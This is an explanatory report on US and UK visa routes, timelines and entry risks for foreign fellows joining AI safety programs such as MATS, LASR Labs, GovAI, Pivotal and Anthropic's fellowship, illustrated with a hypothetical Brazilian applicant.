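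3. She pays the SEVIS fee, completes the DS-160 and books an interview at a US consulate.
4. A consular officer interviews her and approves the visa, refuses it or holds the application for further checks.
5. She flies to California, no more than 30 days before the start date on the DS-2019. After she reports her arrival, the sponsor confirms it in SEVIS and monitors her stay.

Canadians don't need to go to a consulate. SLMath's *Information on Exchange Visitor J-1 Visa* (2023), written for visitors to a mathematics institute in Berkeley, tells them to apply at the airport or land border with their DS-2019.

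The schedule is tight for everyone else. The American Immigration Council's *Research Scholar* estimates about eight weeks from gathering documents to receiving the visa, with the sponsor's decision in the fifth week. If MATS sent Renata's offer on Friday, November 13, and she started that day, she would hear from a sponsor by about December 18 and have her visa around January 8, eleven days before the program starts. She would have only three weeks for the consular stage, over Christmas and New Year.

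Eight weeks is a sponsor's estimate and could be optimistic. Berkeley Lab allows a month for its own office's work, then a week to several months for the visa. The summer schedule isn't much easier, since MATS planned to send its summer 2026 decisions between mid-March and early April for a June start, leaving eight to eleven weeks.

Renata can save time by collecting her documents in October, while mentors are still reviewing applications. She should wait to buy a ticket, because the State Department advises against making travel arrangements before the visa arrives. If the visa comes late, she may still be able to join, since MATS sometimes accepts late arrivals and the sponsor can move the start date in SEVIS. MIT's *Visa Delays and Department of State Security Clearances* mentions this as one of the changes a delay can require. If the visa comes too late even for a delayed start, London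 is the usual fallback.

### Why did MATS switch to the J-1?

MATS changed its visa advice between December 2025 and early June 2026. In its December FAQ, it directed foreign fellows to the B-1 or ESTA. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a call that closed in January, mentions no visa route. In its call for the autumn cohort, due June 7, MATS offers "J1 visa support if needed", and it repeats the offer in its winter call. The December FAQ was already partly out of date, since it gave dates for winter 2026 in one place and summer 2025 in another. Its visa advice may have been old too, so MATS could have decided on the change before it updated the page.

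None of these announcements gives a reason. A longer program can't be the reason, because the winter 2026 cohort also ran for 82 days, from January 5 to March 27.

The extension is a more likely reason for the change. Under the old FAQ, fellows had to raise their own money for it, and London was the default location. MATS now arranges the funding and recommends Berkeley as one of the locations, and someone who stays there for another 6 or 12 months needs more than visitor status. MATS also now says that it provides the stipend itself and no longer names AI Safety Support as the payer, which makes the fellowship look more like paid work at a US organization. Either change would have been a good reason to stop relying on the B-1. Or MATS may have wanted to avoid refusals at the airport at a time of stricter enforcement. All of this is inference from the timing.

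With the switch to the J-1, a French fellow who could once have entered after a three-day online application now needs a sponsor, a consular interview and perhaps eight weeks. Renata would have needed an interview for the B-1 anyway, so the J-1 adds a few weeks of paperwork at the beginning but gives her a clear right to her stipend and a status that can cover an extension.

### Working on a student visa: CPT and OPT

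A foreign student already at an American university may not need a new visa. Most of these students hold an F-1, which comes with two kinds of permission to work in jobs related to their degree. Both allow paid work, and neither requires a trip to a consulate.

Curricular practical training (CPT) is for students who haven't finished their degree. The university authorizes it, usually after one full academic year of study, and adds the host and dates to the student's I-20 certificate. The work has to be an integral part of the curriculum, such as an internship that the degree requires or that earns course credit. A doctoral student in computer science could meet this condition if her department has a suitable course and her adviser agrees that the fellowship belongs in her studies. A student whose department has no such course may not qualify, however relevant the research is. Twelve months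 of full-time CPT would end a student's right to optional practical training (OPT) at that degree level, but a twelve-week fellowship wouldn't affect it.

Optional practical training (OPT) gives students up to 12 months of work in their field, usually after graduation. They don't need a job offer to apply. The university recommends them, but US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles applications from people already in the country, has to approve the request and issue a work permit, which can take months. A student who graduates in December and waits for a MATS offer in mid-November before applying could easily still be without a permit on January 19. She can apply up to 90 days before she finishes her degree, so she could apply in September and use the permit for another job if MATS turns her down.

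Graduates in science and technology can apply for another 24 months. For this extension, they need an employer that uses E-Verify, the government's system for checking work authorization, and signs a formal training plan. A fellowship that calls its money a grant and its fellows independent researchers may not count as an employer. The first 12 months, by contrast, can include unpaid and self-employed work.

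Students on J-1 visas have a similar benefit called academic training, which Berkeley Lab says lasts 18 to 36 months and can be paid or unpaid. An F-1 graduate can also apply to become a J-1 Research Scholar without leaving the country. According to Nice, USCIS will process this change faster for an extra fee.

### Entry bans by nationality

Nationality alone rules out some applicants. A presidential proclamation that took effect on January 1, 2026, restricts entry for nationals of 39 countries, and Nice still gave that number in May. About half of the countries, including Iran, Afghanistan and Syria, are under a nearly complete ban. For almost all the others, including Nigeria, Senegal and Venezuela, the proclamation suspends immigrant visas and the main temporary ones, including B-1, F-1 and J-1. The list has grown since the first version in June 2025, so applicants from countries near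 or similar to those listed should check it again before they book an interview.

MATS's switch from the B-1 to the J-1 therefore makes no difference to a Nigerian applicant in Lagos, who can't normally get either. Some of the people MATS accepts can't come to Berkeley. The proclamation exempts people who already held a valid visa when it took effect, and dual nationals who travel on the passport of a country that isn't on the list, such as an Iranian using a Canadian passport.

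The ban restricts entry, so it doesn't force nationals of the 39 countries who already live in the United States to leave. But USCIS has put their applications on hold, and Nice reports that even those who paid for faster processing had not received approval to change status. An Iranian doctoral student who wants to move from an F-1 to a J-1 for a fellowship could wait indefinitely. OPT applications may also be put on hold, because they need a decision from USCIS. CPT is safer because the university authorizes it.

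In January 2026 the State Department paused immigrant visas, which are for people moving to the United States permanently, for nationals of 75 countries, including Brazil. Amusement Today's *IAAPA*, a notice from a trade association for amusement parks, which hire many seasonal workers on J-1 visas, reports that official sources confirmed the pause applies only to immigrant visas. It doesn't affect J-1, B-1 or F-1 visas, so the pause alone shouldn't keep Renata from going to Berkeley.

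### Interviews, online checks and refusals

The interview is the least predictable stage because waiting times vary between consulates and can change within weeks. Since September 2025, the State Department has told applicants to apply in the country where they live or hold citizenship, so a fellow can no longer count on flying to a neighboring country with a shorter wait. Renata can apply at the consulate in Recife, but a Brazilian staying briefly in Portugal might have to return to Brazil to apply.

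The American Institute of Physics reported on a survey about visa problems in professional travel. Thirty-eight percent of respondents had trouble scheduling an interview, 12 percent couldn't get one before their travel date, and 22 percent had administrative delays that lasted beyond that date. People who have had visa trouble are more likely to answer a survey about it, so these figures probably overstate the risk. They also cover trips to events with fixed dates, while a fellow can sometimes join a program a week late, but fellows would face the same kinds of delay.

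Since June 2025, consular officers have had to review the online presence of everyone who applies for an F-1 student or J-1 exchange visa, and applicants must set their social media profiles to public. This check doesn't routinely apply to business visitors. The DS-160 also requires the account names applicants have used in the past five years. Omitting an account could cause more trouble than most posts would, because the officer may treat the omission as a false statement. The new route adds these requirements for the French fellow who would once have come on ESTA.

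Some applications then go into administrative processing, which means further checks after the interview. Officers can use it for people who work on sensitive technologies, which probably include advanced AI. A plain description of the project may help, especially for fellows in MATS's security or biosecurity tracks, whose project titles can sound alarming to someone outside the field. Neither the sponsor nor the program can do much to speed up these checks, and MIT tells its departments that it can do little for scholars who are waiting on them.

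The most common reason for refusing a temporary visa is that the applicant hasn't shown she will go home. The law requires officers to assume that B-1 and J-1 applicants plan to immigrate until the applicants show otherwise. Fellows are often in their twenties, with no house or children and a job they are about to leave, so they have little evidence that they will return. Programs also advertise how many of their alumni go on to jobs in the field, many of which are in California. Renata has to answer truthfully if the officer asks about her plans. A letter from her employer in Recife promising to hold her job until May would help.

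Visa refusal rates also vary by nationality. The State Department publishes annual rates by nationality for B visas, and they range from a few percent to more than half. A country generally needs a rate below 3 percent to join the Visa Waiver Program. For the J-1, the department publishes only worldwide totals. The B rates are a rough guide at best to J-1 refusals, because J-1 applicants have a sponsor's certificate and proof of funding, while many B applicants are tourists with neither.

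### Two rules that could change the J-1

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried in 2026 to change how long students and exchange visitors may stay. F-1 and J-1 holders have long been admitted for "duration of status", which lets them stay as long as they follow the terms of their program. Reuters' *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students, journalists* (2026) reported in July on a final rule that would replace this with a fixed period of up to four years. To stay longer, they would have to apply to DHS or leave and re-enter.

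The rule was due to take effect on September 15. A federal court postponed it the day before, according to the National Law Review, so F-1 and J-1 holders still enter for duration of status. The court hasn't decided whether the rule is lawful, and it could take effect later.

Even if it did, it would hardly affect a twelve-week fellow, because her program ends long before four years are up. It would matter more to a fellow who wins an extension after arriving. Currently, her sponsor can extend her program by updating SEVIS and issuing a new DS-2019. Under the rule, if DHS had admitted her only until April, she would also need DHS's approval or a trip abroad. She could avoid this if her sponsor put a later end date on her first DS-2019, but the sponsor may not want to before MATS has awarded the extension.

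On July 30, the State Department proposed a separate set of changes to the J-1. Chadha's *US plans biggest overhaul of J-1 visa rules in over 25 years* describes a new deadline for requesting extensions, with no exceptions for late requests. It would apply only to people who want to stay beyond the maximum for their category, which is five years for a Research Scholar. A Research Scholar at MATS would reach 15 months at most.

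Two smaller parts of the proposal are more relevant to fellows. Sponsors would have 30 days, instead of 120, to correct certain errors in SEVIS. The current limit is longer than the main program, so a sponsor can still fix a January mistake that it discovers in March. Under the proposal, it might have to ask the State Department to reinstate the fellow. The department could also end a fellow's program for unauthorized employment, which would make it risky to keep a freelance client without asking the sponsor first. The public had 60 days to comment, until about the end of September. The department would still have to consider the comments and publish a final rule, so the changes are unlikely to apply to fellows who arrive in January.

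### At the airport

In April 2026, China's foreign ministry said that border officers at Seattle's airport had questioned and turned back about 20 Chinese scholars who held valid visas for academic conferences. Caixin's *The Absurd Reality of Rejecting Foreign Scholars at the Border* (2026) relays the ministry's account, which doesn't include the officers' reasons. Twenty people are a tiny share of the Chinese researchers who enter the United States each year, but the incident gives a Chinese fellow reason to arrive a few days early and keep the program's phone number at hand.

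Border officers mainly want to know whether a traveler's plans match her visa category. A J-1 fellow can show this with her DS-2019, which lists her sponsor, host, funding and dates. She should carry it in her hand luggage, because she will need it before she can collect her suitcase.

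## How can a foreign fellow enter the United Kingdom, and what can stop them?

Renata could enter the UK as a visitor or on a sponsored visa. Some foreign fellows also qualify for a visa that lets them work for almost anyone, a kind of visa the United States offers to few people outside its universities. British and Irish citizens and people already settled in the UK need none of these.

| Route | Who can use it | Research and pay | Longest stay | Usual decision time | Where to apply |
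|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Visitor | Scientists, researchers and academics on a visit | Independent research or research for a job abroad; expenses, but no wage from a UK source | 6 months; 12 for some overseas academics | 3 weeks for a visa; many nationals only need an online authorization | Outside the UK |
| Government Authorised Exchange (GAE) | People with a licensed sponsor and a place on an approved scheme | The sponsored role, paid at least the minimum wage | 12 or 24 months, depending on the scheme | 3 weeks | Outside the UK, except for a few students |
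| Youth Mobility | People aged 18 to 30, or 35 for some nationalities, from a short list of countries | Almost any job | 2 years, with a third for some nationals | 3 weeks | Outside the UK |
| High Potential Individual | Recent graduates of listed universities outside the UK | Almost any job | 2 years; 3 with a PhD | 3 weeks from abroad, 8 from inside the UK | Either |
| Graduate | People who have just finished a UK degree on a Student visa | Almost any job | 18 months if they apply from January 1, 2027; 3 years with a PhD | 8 weeks | Inside the UK |

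The decision times start only when the applicant has paid and proved her identity, which can mean waiting for an appointment to give fingerprints.

### Visiting as a researcher

The Standard Visitor route is the closest British equivalent to the B-1 and ESTA. According to the government's guide, *Visit the UK as a Standard Visitor*, scientists, researchers and academics can do research for up to six months, "either as part of your job or independently". Six months is long enough for any of the main programs in London or Cambridge.

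Brazilians, EU citizens and many others don't need a visa for a visit of this length. Instead, they apply for an Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA) in an app. Under the visitor rules, *Immigration Rules Appendix V*, they can normally ask for permission to enter when they arrive. Other nationals, including Indians, Chinese and Nigerians, need a visit visa before they travel.

As in the United States, the stipend is hard to fit into the visitor rules. A visitor can't take payment from a UK source for what she does in the country, apart from reasonable travel and living expenses and a few narrow exceptions. She also can't do an internship or work placement. *Overseas Visitors*, a London School of Economics guide for staff, warns that visitors can't do anything that could count as employment, even without pay. A program therefore can't solve the problem just by leaving out the stipend.

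The exceptions don't help much either. *Immigration Rules Appendix Visitor*, which lists what visitors may do, allows certain paid engagements, such as a lecture by an expert, but only in the first 30 days of a visit. Visitors can also attend seminars, volunteer for a registered charity for up to 30 days in total, and work remotely for an employer abroad if this isn't the main purpose of the trip. A fellow on leave from a job in Toronto could answer her colleagues' emails, but she would still need the research provision to cover the fellowship itself.

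Pivotal has relied on that provision. Pivotal Research's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024), a guide for its fellows, tells them to enter as Standard Visitors under the government's "visit as an academic" rules. It tells those who need a visit visa to contact the organizers. Pivotal offers help and some money, but fellows are responsible for getting their own documents. The guide describes the stipend as money for living expenses, which is the description most likely to satisfy the payment rule. The guide dates from May 2024, more than two years ago, so fellows in a new cohort should ask whether Pivotal still uses this route.

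Pivotal's reading is defensible. A fellow doesn't fill a vacancy, has a large say in her project and publishes the results under her own name. But she works full-time under a mentor, and a skeptical officer could call that a work placement. GovAI's research fellows choose their own questions, so their work may be the most independent, but they can't enter as visitors because GovAI pays them a salary. LASR Labs assigns people to supervised teams, so their work is harder to describe as independent research.

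It is also unclear who counts as a researcher. The government's guide requires a job at an overseas academic institution only for stays of more than six months. Some universities are stricter. The University of Cambridge requires academic visitors to hold a job at an academic institution abroad throughout the visit, and excludes current overseas students. In *Types of Standard Visitor visas*, the University of Oxford also asks for proof of academic employment abroad. LSE mentions no such condition for visits of up to six months.

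These are universities' policies for their own guests, so they don't bind Pivotal or a border officer, but they show how cautiously institutions with immigration staff treat this route. Under Cambridge's policy, neither Renata nor a doctoral student from São Paulo would qualify. Under the wording of the government's guide, the doctoral student has a good case, while Renata, a software engineer coming to do research, would have to persuade an officer that she counts as a researcher. A published paper or an earlier research project would help her.

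An overseas student may also be able to come as a Standard Visitor. The University of Edinburgh's *Permitted activities and restrictions* lists research at a UK institution and short courses at accredited institutions among the activities permitted for Standard Visitors. The research option could suit a student whose mentor works at a British university, but a shared office like LISA is unlikely to count as such an institution.

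The immigration law firm Fragomen worked with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on a July 2023 report about how visitor visas affect short research trips. The government revised the visitor rules in January 2024, so the report describes the earlier version.

New rules on right-to-work checks could make programs more careful. Imperial College London (2026) tells its staff that, from October 1, 2026, the checks will extend beyond ordinary employees to people with a "worker's contract" and individual subcontractors. Imperial plans to check honorary and visiting researchers too while it works out what the rules require. If a fellowship agreement counted as a worker's contract, the program would have to check the fellow's right to work, and a fellow who entered as a visitor would fail. The rules apply only to arrangements that begin on or after October 1, so the winter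 2027 cohorts are among the first they could affect.

Six months is usually too short for a main program and a full extension. Pivotal's summer 2026 cohort started on June 29, so a visitor who arrived that day would have had to leave by late December, which left about four months for an extension after the main program. Academics can stay for up to 12 months, but they need a visa whatever their nationality. They also need a current job in their field at an institution abroad and, usually, a PhD. A professor on sabbatical could meet these conditions, but few fellows could.

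### The sponsored exchange visa

The Government Authorised Exchange visa is designed for temporary research, training and work experience, and its official description mentions fellowships. It allows the fellow to be paid and can last long enough to cover an extension of the fellowship. However, sponsors are hard to find because most organizations can't act as one.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, wants to avoid having many small schemes on the Government Authorised Exchange route. According to its guidance for sponsors, *Workers and Temporary Workers* (2025), employers normally can't sponsor people on this route, even if they hold a license for another type of visa. Instead, an "overarching sponsor" runs each approved scheme, takes responsibility for the visas and places people with host organizations. There are exceptions for universities and for organizations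 endorsed by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. *Immigration Rules Appendix Government Authorised Exchange schemes* lists the approved schemes and the maximum stay on each.

A small nonprofit that wants to bring in fellows therefore has to join an existing scheme or get UKRI's endorsement. LASR Labs promises support for GAE visas but doesn't say whose scheme it uses. GovAI says it can sponsor three-month temporary work visas but doesn't name the type. It is most likely GAE, because the other temporary work visas are for groups such as seasonal farm workers, performers and unpaid charity workers.

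The scheme also determines whether a fellow could stay for an extension. Work experience schemes allow stays of up to 12 months, while research and training schemes allow up to 24. The research schemes cover projects at universities and at other research institutions that a government department has approved. The newer *Sponsor a Government Authorised Exchange worker* (2026) still sets the maximum stay at two years.

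*Immigration Rules Appendix Temporary Work* sets several conditions for the fellow's role. The role must be on the government's list of skilled occupations, and the pay and hours must comply with employment law. It must also be "supernumerary", meaning additional to the host's normal staff and not filling a vacancy, even temporarily. Fellowships easily meet this condition, since nobody replaces a fellow who leaves.

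The pay is also high enough, at about twice the adult minimum wage or more. At 40 hours a week, GovAI's £12,000 for 12 weeks comes to £25 an hour, and LASR's £15,000 for 13 weeks comes to about £29. A sponsored fellow doesn't necessarily become an employee. LSE uses GAE visas for researchers who live on outside grants and aren't employed by the school.

If LASR offered Renata a place, she would go through these steps:

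1. The sponsor issues a certificate of sponsorship, an electronic record of her role, dates, hours and pay. It has to explain why the role is supernumerary.
2. She applies online within three months of receiving the certificate, and no more than three months before the program starts.
3. She shows that she has had at least £1,270 in savings for 28 days, unless the sponsor guarantees her first month's costs.
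4. She proves her identity, probably by giving her fingerprints and photograph at a visa application center. The nearest center can be in another city or even another country.
5. She receives a decision, usually within three weeks, and a digital visa. She can enter the UK up to 14 days before her start date and stay for up to 14 days after the program ends.

LASR sends offers in November for a January 11 start, which leaves a tight but possible six to ten weeks. If Renata received her offer on November 20 and her certificate two weeks later, she could give her fingerprints in early December and hear back around Christmas. GovAI makes its decisions in October for a January 18 start. LSE tells its departments to allow at least three months, which GovAI's schedule roughly provides and LASR's doesn't. However, LSE's estimate has to cover slower cases, including people who need security clearance.

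GovAI warns fellows that they will have to stay in the country where they apply for some time while the application is pending, so someone who travels a lot should choose that country carefully. A fellow who plans to spend December with family abroad might do better to apply there, if she is allowed to, than to apply at home and miss the trip.

Fellows generally can't switch to a GAE visa from inside the UK, so someone who arrives as a visitor and then accepts a sponsored place has to leave and apply from abroad. The main exception is for people on Student visas who have completed a UK degree and take an internship directly related to it, or training they need for a professional qualification. Anyone who changes sponsor also has to make a new application, according to *Government Authorised Exchange visa (Temporary Work)*, the government's guide for applicants, so a LASR fellow who then won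 a place at GovAI would have to apply again.

A GAE fellow has more freedom than a visitor. She can take a second job for up to 20 hours a week, with limits on the type of work. Her partner and children can apply to come with her, and her partner can take almost any job. However, her sponsor has to report unauthorized absences and important changes to her role. LSE tells departments that a sponsored researcher can't start work from abroad and arrive later. It also says sponsors can usually move the start date by up to 28 days, but a LASR fellow who arrived that late would join after the teams had formed and started work.

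The visa route for ERA:AI, ERA's program in Cambridge, is less clear because its winter call doesn't name one. The call describes the fellowship as paid, which would fit a GAE visa better than visitor entry unless the money only covers expenses. ERA also invites PhD students, whom the University of Cambridge wouldn't accept as academic visitors, although ERA may not follow the university's policy. A fellow who needs a visa should ask ERA about the route before accepting a place. Early applicants may have more time to arrange a visa, because ERA sends offers as soon as it finds suitable candidates.

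### Visas that need no sponsor

Some fellows can get permission to work without involving the program. The Youth Mobility, High Potential Individual and Graduate visas allow almost any job, so fellows who hold one can accept a stipend or a salary regardless of whether their research counts as independent. They can also switch programs, including to one that offers no visa support.

Eligibility for the Youth Mobility visa depends on nationality and age. Australians, Canadians, New Zealanders and South Koreans can apply up to the age of 35, and people from Japan, Iceland, Uruguay and a few other places up to 30. Applicants from Hong Kong and Taiwan must first be selected in a ballot, as must Indians under a similar scheme for young graduates. Applicants need savings and can't bring children who live with them or depend on them financially. The visa lasts two years, and Australians, Canadians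 and New Zealanders can extend it by a year. Renata can't use this visa because Brazil isn't on the list of eligible countries.

The High Potential Individual visa is for people who earned a degree in the past five years from a leading university outside the UK. The government publishes a list of eligible universities for each year. It expanded the list in November 2025 and introduced a cap of 8,000 applications a year, according to Imperial College London. Since January 2026, new applicants have also needed English at level B2, which is upper-intermediate. A recent Stanford graduate of any nationality could probably use this visa. Renata couldn't if her degree is from a university in Recife, because none there ranks high enough.

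A Graduate visa is only for people who have completed a degree in the UK, and they must apply from inside the country before their Student visa expires. For applicants without a PhD, the visa lasts two years if they apply by December 31, 2026, and 18 months if they apply later. Even 18 months would cover a 12-week program and a 12-month extension. If applicants leave the UK before they get a decision, the Home Office will treat their application as withdrawn.

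These visas make nationality and education matter more than research ability. A Canadian and a Brazilian could have the same mentor and equally good projects, but the Canadian could arrange two years in London without the program's help. She would still need to start early, because even a visa without a sponsor takes about three weeks after her appointment.

### Can fellows need security clearance?

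Some foreign researchers need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) before they can work on sensitive subjects in the UK. The scheme is meant to keep knowledge from reaching foreign weapons programs. *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists artificial intelligence, computer science, software engineering and mathematics, so it would cover most technical AI safety projects. It doesn't list law, politics or economics, so most governance fellows can ignore the scheme. Fellows in technical governance should check how their host classifies their project.

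Whether a technical fellow needs an ATAS certificate mostly depends on her sponsor or host. A GAE applicant needs one only if her sponsor is also licensed to sponsor students, her job has one of the listed occupation codes, and her work includes research at PhD level or above in a listed subject. Visitors need one for research at an institution with a student license. Universities normally have that license but nonprofits in shared offices normally don't, so most fellows at LISA or GovAI probably won't need a certificate.

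That could change with the arrangement. If a university sponsored a LASR fellow's visa, she might need a certificate even if the same project would require none under a different sponsor. Some LASR supervisors come from British universities, and a visitor who did part of her project in her supervisor's university lab could need clearance before she started there, even if the university has no role in the program.

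Citizens of 38 countries, including those of the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, are exempt from the certificate requirement, but citizens of Brazil, India and China are not. Dual nationals are exempt if they use a passport from a listed country for their visa. A fellow on a Graduate visa needs a certificate only if she also takes a course in a listed subject. On a High Potential Individual visa, she may also need one for research.

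The long wait is a serious problem for a short fellowship. The government's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, states that applications take at least 30 working days and can't be expedited. At Imperial, most take 6 to 16 weeks, and some take three to six months. If Renata had to apply on November 20, she could expect a certificate in early January at the earliest. She couldn't submit her GAE application until then, so she would miss the January 11 start.

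The application also requires a research statement agreed with the host, so the researcher is expected to know what she will work on when she applies. She needs a new certificate if the content or scope of the project changes. LASR fellows and GovAI's research fellows settle on a project only after they arrive. A program whose fellows needed ATAS would have to settle their projects months earlier or describe them broadly enough to allow for later choices.

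### MATS's London office as a substitute for Berkeley

If a fellow can't get a US visa, MATS says it is "likely to be able to support participation from our London office". In another answer on the same page, it says visa support isn't available for London. Both can be true if MATS provides a place in the office, housing and the usual stipend, but the fellow has to arrange her own permission to be in Britain.

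Starting in London instead works well for a fellow who already has permission to work in the UK. A British citizen whose J-1 interview is delayed can start there on time. So can an Indian with a Graduate visa, or an Iranian with a dependant's visa whose partner works in the UK. A Canadian under 36 could apply for Youth Mobility, but to start with everyone else, she would have to apply before she knew whether her J-1 had failed.

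Someone like Renata, who can visit without a visa, is in a less certain position. She could get an ETA and fly to London soon after a refusal in Recife. Her stipend might cause fewer problems than one from a London program, because the rule against paying visitors applies to money from a UK source and MATS is based in the United States. She should still check which organization would pay her. Even if the payer is American, it would remain unclear whether she counts as a researcher and whether her project is independent research.

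MATS describes its stipend as a grant for independent research and a "US-based" educational seminar program. Calling it a grant for independent research helps a visitor, but a border officer might wonder why someone attending an American seminar has come to London for twelve weeks. Renata would need a letter that explains what she will do in London, who will pay her and when she will leave.

People who need a visa even to visit Britain gain much less. For example, the US proclamation keeps a Nigerian researcher in Lagos from getting a J-1, so she needs an alternative to Berkeley. But she would have to apply for a British visit visa with no sponsor and convince a visa officer that a full-time, funded fellowship counts as a visit. If she waited until January 8 for a US decision and then applied to the UK, even with a quick appointment and a decision in three weeks, she wouldn't have an answer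 until January 29, ten days after MATS starts.

Nationals of many other countries on the US list face the same combination of rules. Afghans may be unable to enter the UK at all. Imperial tells its staff that Afghans have been unable to apply for entry clearance, the permission people get before they travel, since March 26, 2026. An Afghan applicant should ask the Home Office which routes this affects, because the government has sometimes closed only some types of visa.

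MATS's London office therefore helps most when the problem is only with US entry, such as a late interview or a refusal by one consular officer. For someone whose passport causes difficulty in both countries, a place at LASR or GovAI would be a better substitute, because those programs can help her get a work visa. She would have to apply before knowing whether she could go to Berkeley, because both programs close applications for the same winter before MATS sends its offers.

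MATS could make London available to more fellows if it joined an approved GAE scheme. Its London fellows already do the kind of temporary research the visa was designed for. MATS would need an overarching sponsor or UKRI's endorsement, and someone would have to handle the sponsor's duties for perhaps a handful of people a year. That work might be hard to justify for one cohort, but MATS could share the arrangement with another London program. Until MATS joins a scheme, London is a dependable fallback only for fellows who already have the right to work there.

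### Refusals and the border

Visitors most often have trouble proving that they will leave the UK. Pivotal suggests a return ticket, evidence of studies or family responsibilities at home, or an employer's letter that approves the time off and states the person's position and salary. It expects a ticket to be enough in most cases, which is sensible for someone who can enter without a visa. But its guide lists flight and hotel bookings among the less useful documents for a visa application, so an applicant in Lagos would need stronger evidence, such as an enrollment certificate or a letter from her employer.

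A fellow who gave up her lease and resigned from her job to take the fellowship has little evidence of ties to home to show an officer, just as she would at a US consulate. She would be better off with a GAE visa, which requires that she genuinely intends to do the sponsored role and can do it, but doesn't require her to prove her ties to home. The sponsor has to guarantee, as far as it knows, that she will leave when her permission ends.

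The Home Office publishes visa decisions by nationality every quarter, so an applicant can look up how often it refuses people from her country. The visit visa figures are only a rough guide, like the American ones. They also leave out people who can visit without a visa, such as Brazilians and French citizens, who can only be refused an ETA or turned away at the border.

A US visa refusal can also complicate a fellow's UK application, because she must say on the form whether another country has refused her a visa. An American officer's doubt that she would go home doesn't bar her from the UK, but a British officer will be considering the same question. She should disclose the refusal and explain it, because a false answer could lead to a long ban. If the UK refuses a GAE application, she can ask for an administrative review, in which another official checks the decision for mistakes. Someone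 refused a visit visa usually has to apply again, which leaves little chance of fixing the problem before a program starts.

At the airport, a French or American visitor can usually go through an automatic gate without speaking to anyone. Passing through the gate admits her as a visitor but doesn't mean her fellowship is allowed, so she could still break the rules by starting it. Brazilians can't use the gates on a visit, so Renata would probably have to explain her plans to an officer. She should carry her invitation letter, proof of her funding and housing, and her return ticket, and describe the fellowship as the letter does.

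## Which applicants can attend which program?

Some programs sponsor or arrange visas for fellows who need them, while others send an invitation letter with advice and leave the application to the fellow. Anthropic accepts only people with permission to work in the country. ERA's *About the Fellowship* doesn't mention a visa route, so ERA is harder to classify.

| Program and place | Policy | Terms |
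|---|---|---|
| MATS, Berkeley | Arranges a visa | J-1, full-time fellows only |
| Constellation: Astra, Berkeley | Arranges a visa or accepts a student visa | J-1, or F-1 with full-time CPT or OPT |
| LASR Labs, London | Arranges a visa | Support for a GAE visa |
| GovAI, London | Sponsors a visa | Three-month temporary work visa |
| ERA, Cambridge | Probably arranges a visa | Visa support, with no route named |
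| Pivotal Research, London | Advises | Invitation letter and a guide to visitor entry, last updated in May 2024 |
| Constellation: Visiting Fellowship, Berkeley | Advises | Guidance through the visa process |
| MATS, London | Offers no visa support | Fellows arrange their own permission |
| Anthropic, in the US, UK or Canada | Requires work authorization | No sponsorship |

Only GovAI says it can sponsor visas itself. The other programs that arrange visas may rely on an outside sponsor, which could turn down someone the program has accepted.

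LASR Labs and Pivotal use different visa routes, and each has a precedent. UKRI's *Getting a Global Talent visa to do research in the UK*, updated in July 2026, points people coming for short research or a fellowship to GAE, as LASR does. Imperial's *Global Fellowships* tells fellows staying less than six months to apply for a Standard Visitor visa with an invitation letter and proof of funding, which is close to Pivotal's approach. But Imperial is a university, so its fellows can more easily show that they are coming for academic research.

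Pivotal Research fellows prepare their own documents for entering the UK. Pivotal's guide isn't meant for people who have a criminal record, have previously been refused entry to the UK, plan to stay more than six months or want to take other work on the same trip. Pivotal asks them to contact the organizers. They should do so before accepting an offer, because some of these circumstances could rule out entry as a visitor.

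### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's fellows must have full-time work authorization in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and be in that country during the program. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so applicants without work authorization can apply but must obtain it independently.

Fellows must be authorized to work in the country where they will do the fellowship. An American would need UK work authorization to spend the four months in London, and an Indian with a Canadian work permit would have to stay in Canada, where Anthropic lists no shared workspace for fellows. The authorization must also cover full-time work, which probably excludes many international students during their courses. *Work Visa & Work Permit UK in 2026*, a guide by the law firm DavidsonMorris, describes UK Student visa holders' work rights as limited during their studies.

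These terms have stayed the same across the cohorts and tracks for which full postings are available. Anthropic used them for the AI Safety track in the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, and used identical wording for the AI Security track. It kept the same visa and location rules in the newest listing, the January 2027 one for the Anthropic Institute track (economics and policy), according to a repost on the job site h.careers. USC Viterbi also lists tracks in machine learning systems and reinforcement learning, and applicants to those should check the current posting.

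The safety and security postings offer workspaces in Berkeley and London, while the Institute listing names only San Francisco. An Institute fellow in London would therefore work remotely, unless Anthropic provided a workspace there. The Institute listing also gives the stipend in euros, although fellows can't do the fellowship from a country that uses the euro.

Anthropic's fellowship postings also include its terms for employees, so a hurried reader could easily misread the policy for fellows. Anthropic sponsors visas for staff, though it can't do so for every role and candidate, and retains an immigration lawyer to help them. It marks these terms as not applying to fellows.

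### Constellation's terms

Constellation is more flexible with its own fellows. For the cohort that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, the call for Astra's technical stream and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* list the same visa terms. Both streams offer support for a J-1 visa. They also accept F-1 students with full-time CPT or OPT, the two kinds of work permission for students, if the university official who handles student visa records (the designated school official) approves.

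A doctoral student can join Astra without changing her visa, but she can't do it on part-time CPT while taking a normal term of coursework. She should ask her university about this before she applies.

Different terms apply to some of the mentors on Astra's page. Constellation marks Joe Benton of Anthropic, and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, as taking part through their own companies' fellowships. An applicant in Bangalore could come on a J-1 visa to work with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, but would presumably have to meet Anthropic's terms to work with Benton. Applicants should check which fellowship a mentor belongs to before ranking mentors.

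The Visiting Fellowship normally pays no stipend, but if money is a barrier, Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help the fellow find other funding. A foreign fellow should settle her funding before applying for a business visa, because a paid residency could undermine her claim to be an unpaid visitor.

### Why might a program not sponsor visas?

Anthropic doesn't explain in its postings why it can't sponsor fellows, and MATS doesn't explain in its FAQ why it provides visas for Berkeley but not London. Any explanation is therefore an inference, though the programs have stated some relevant facts.

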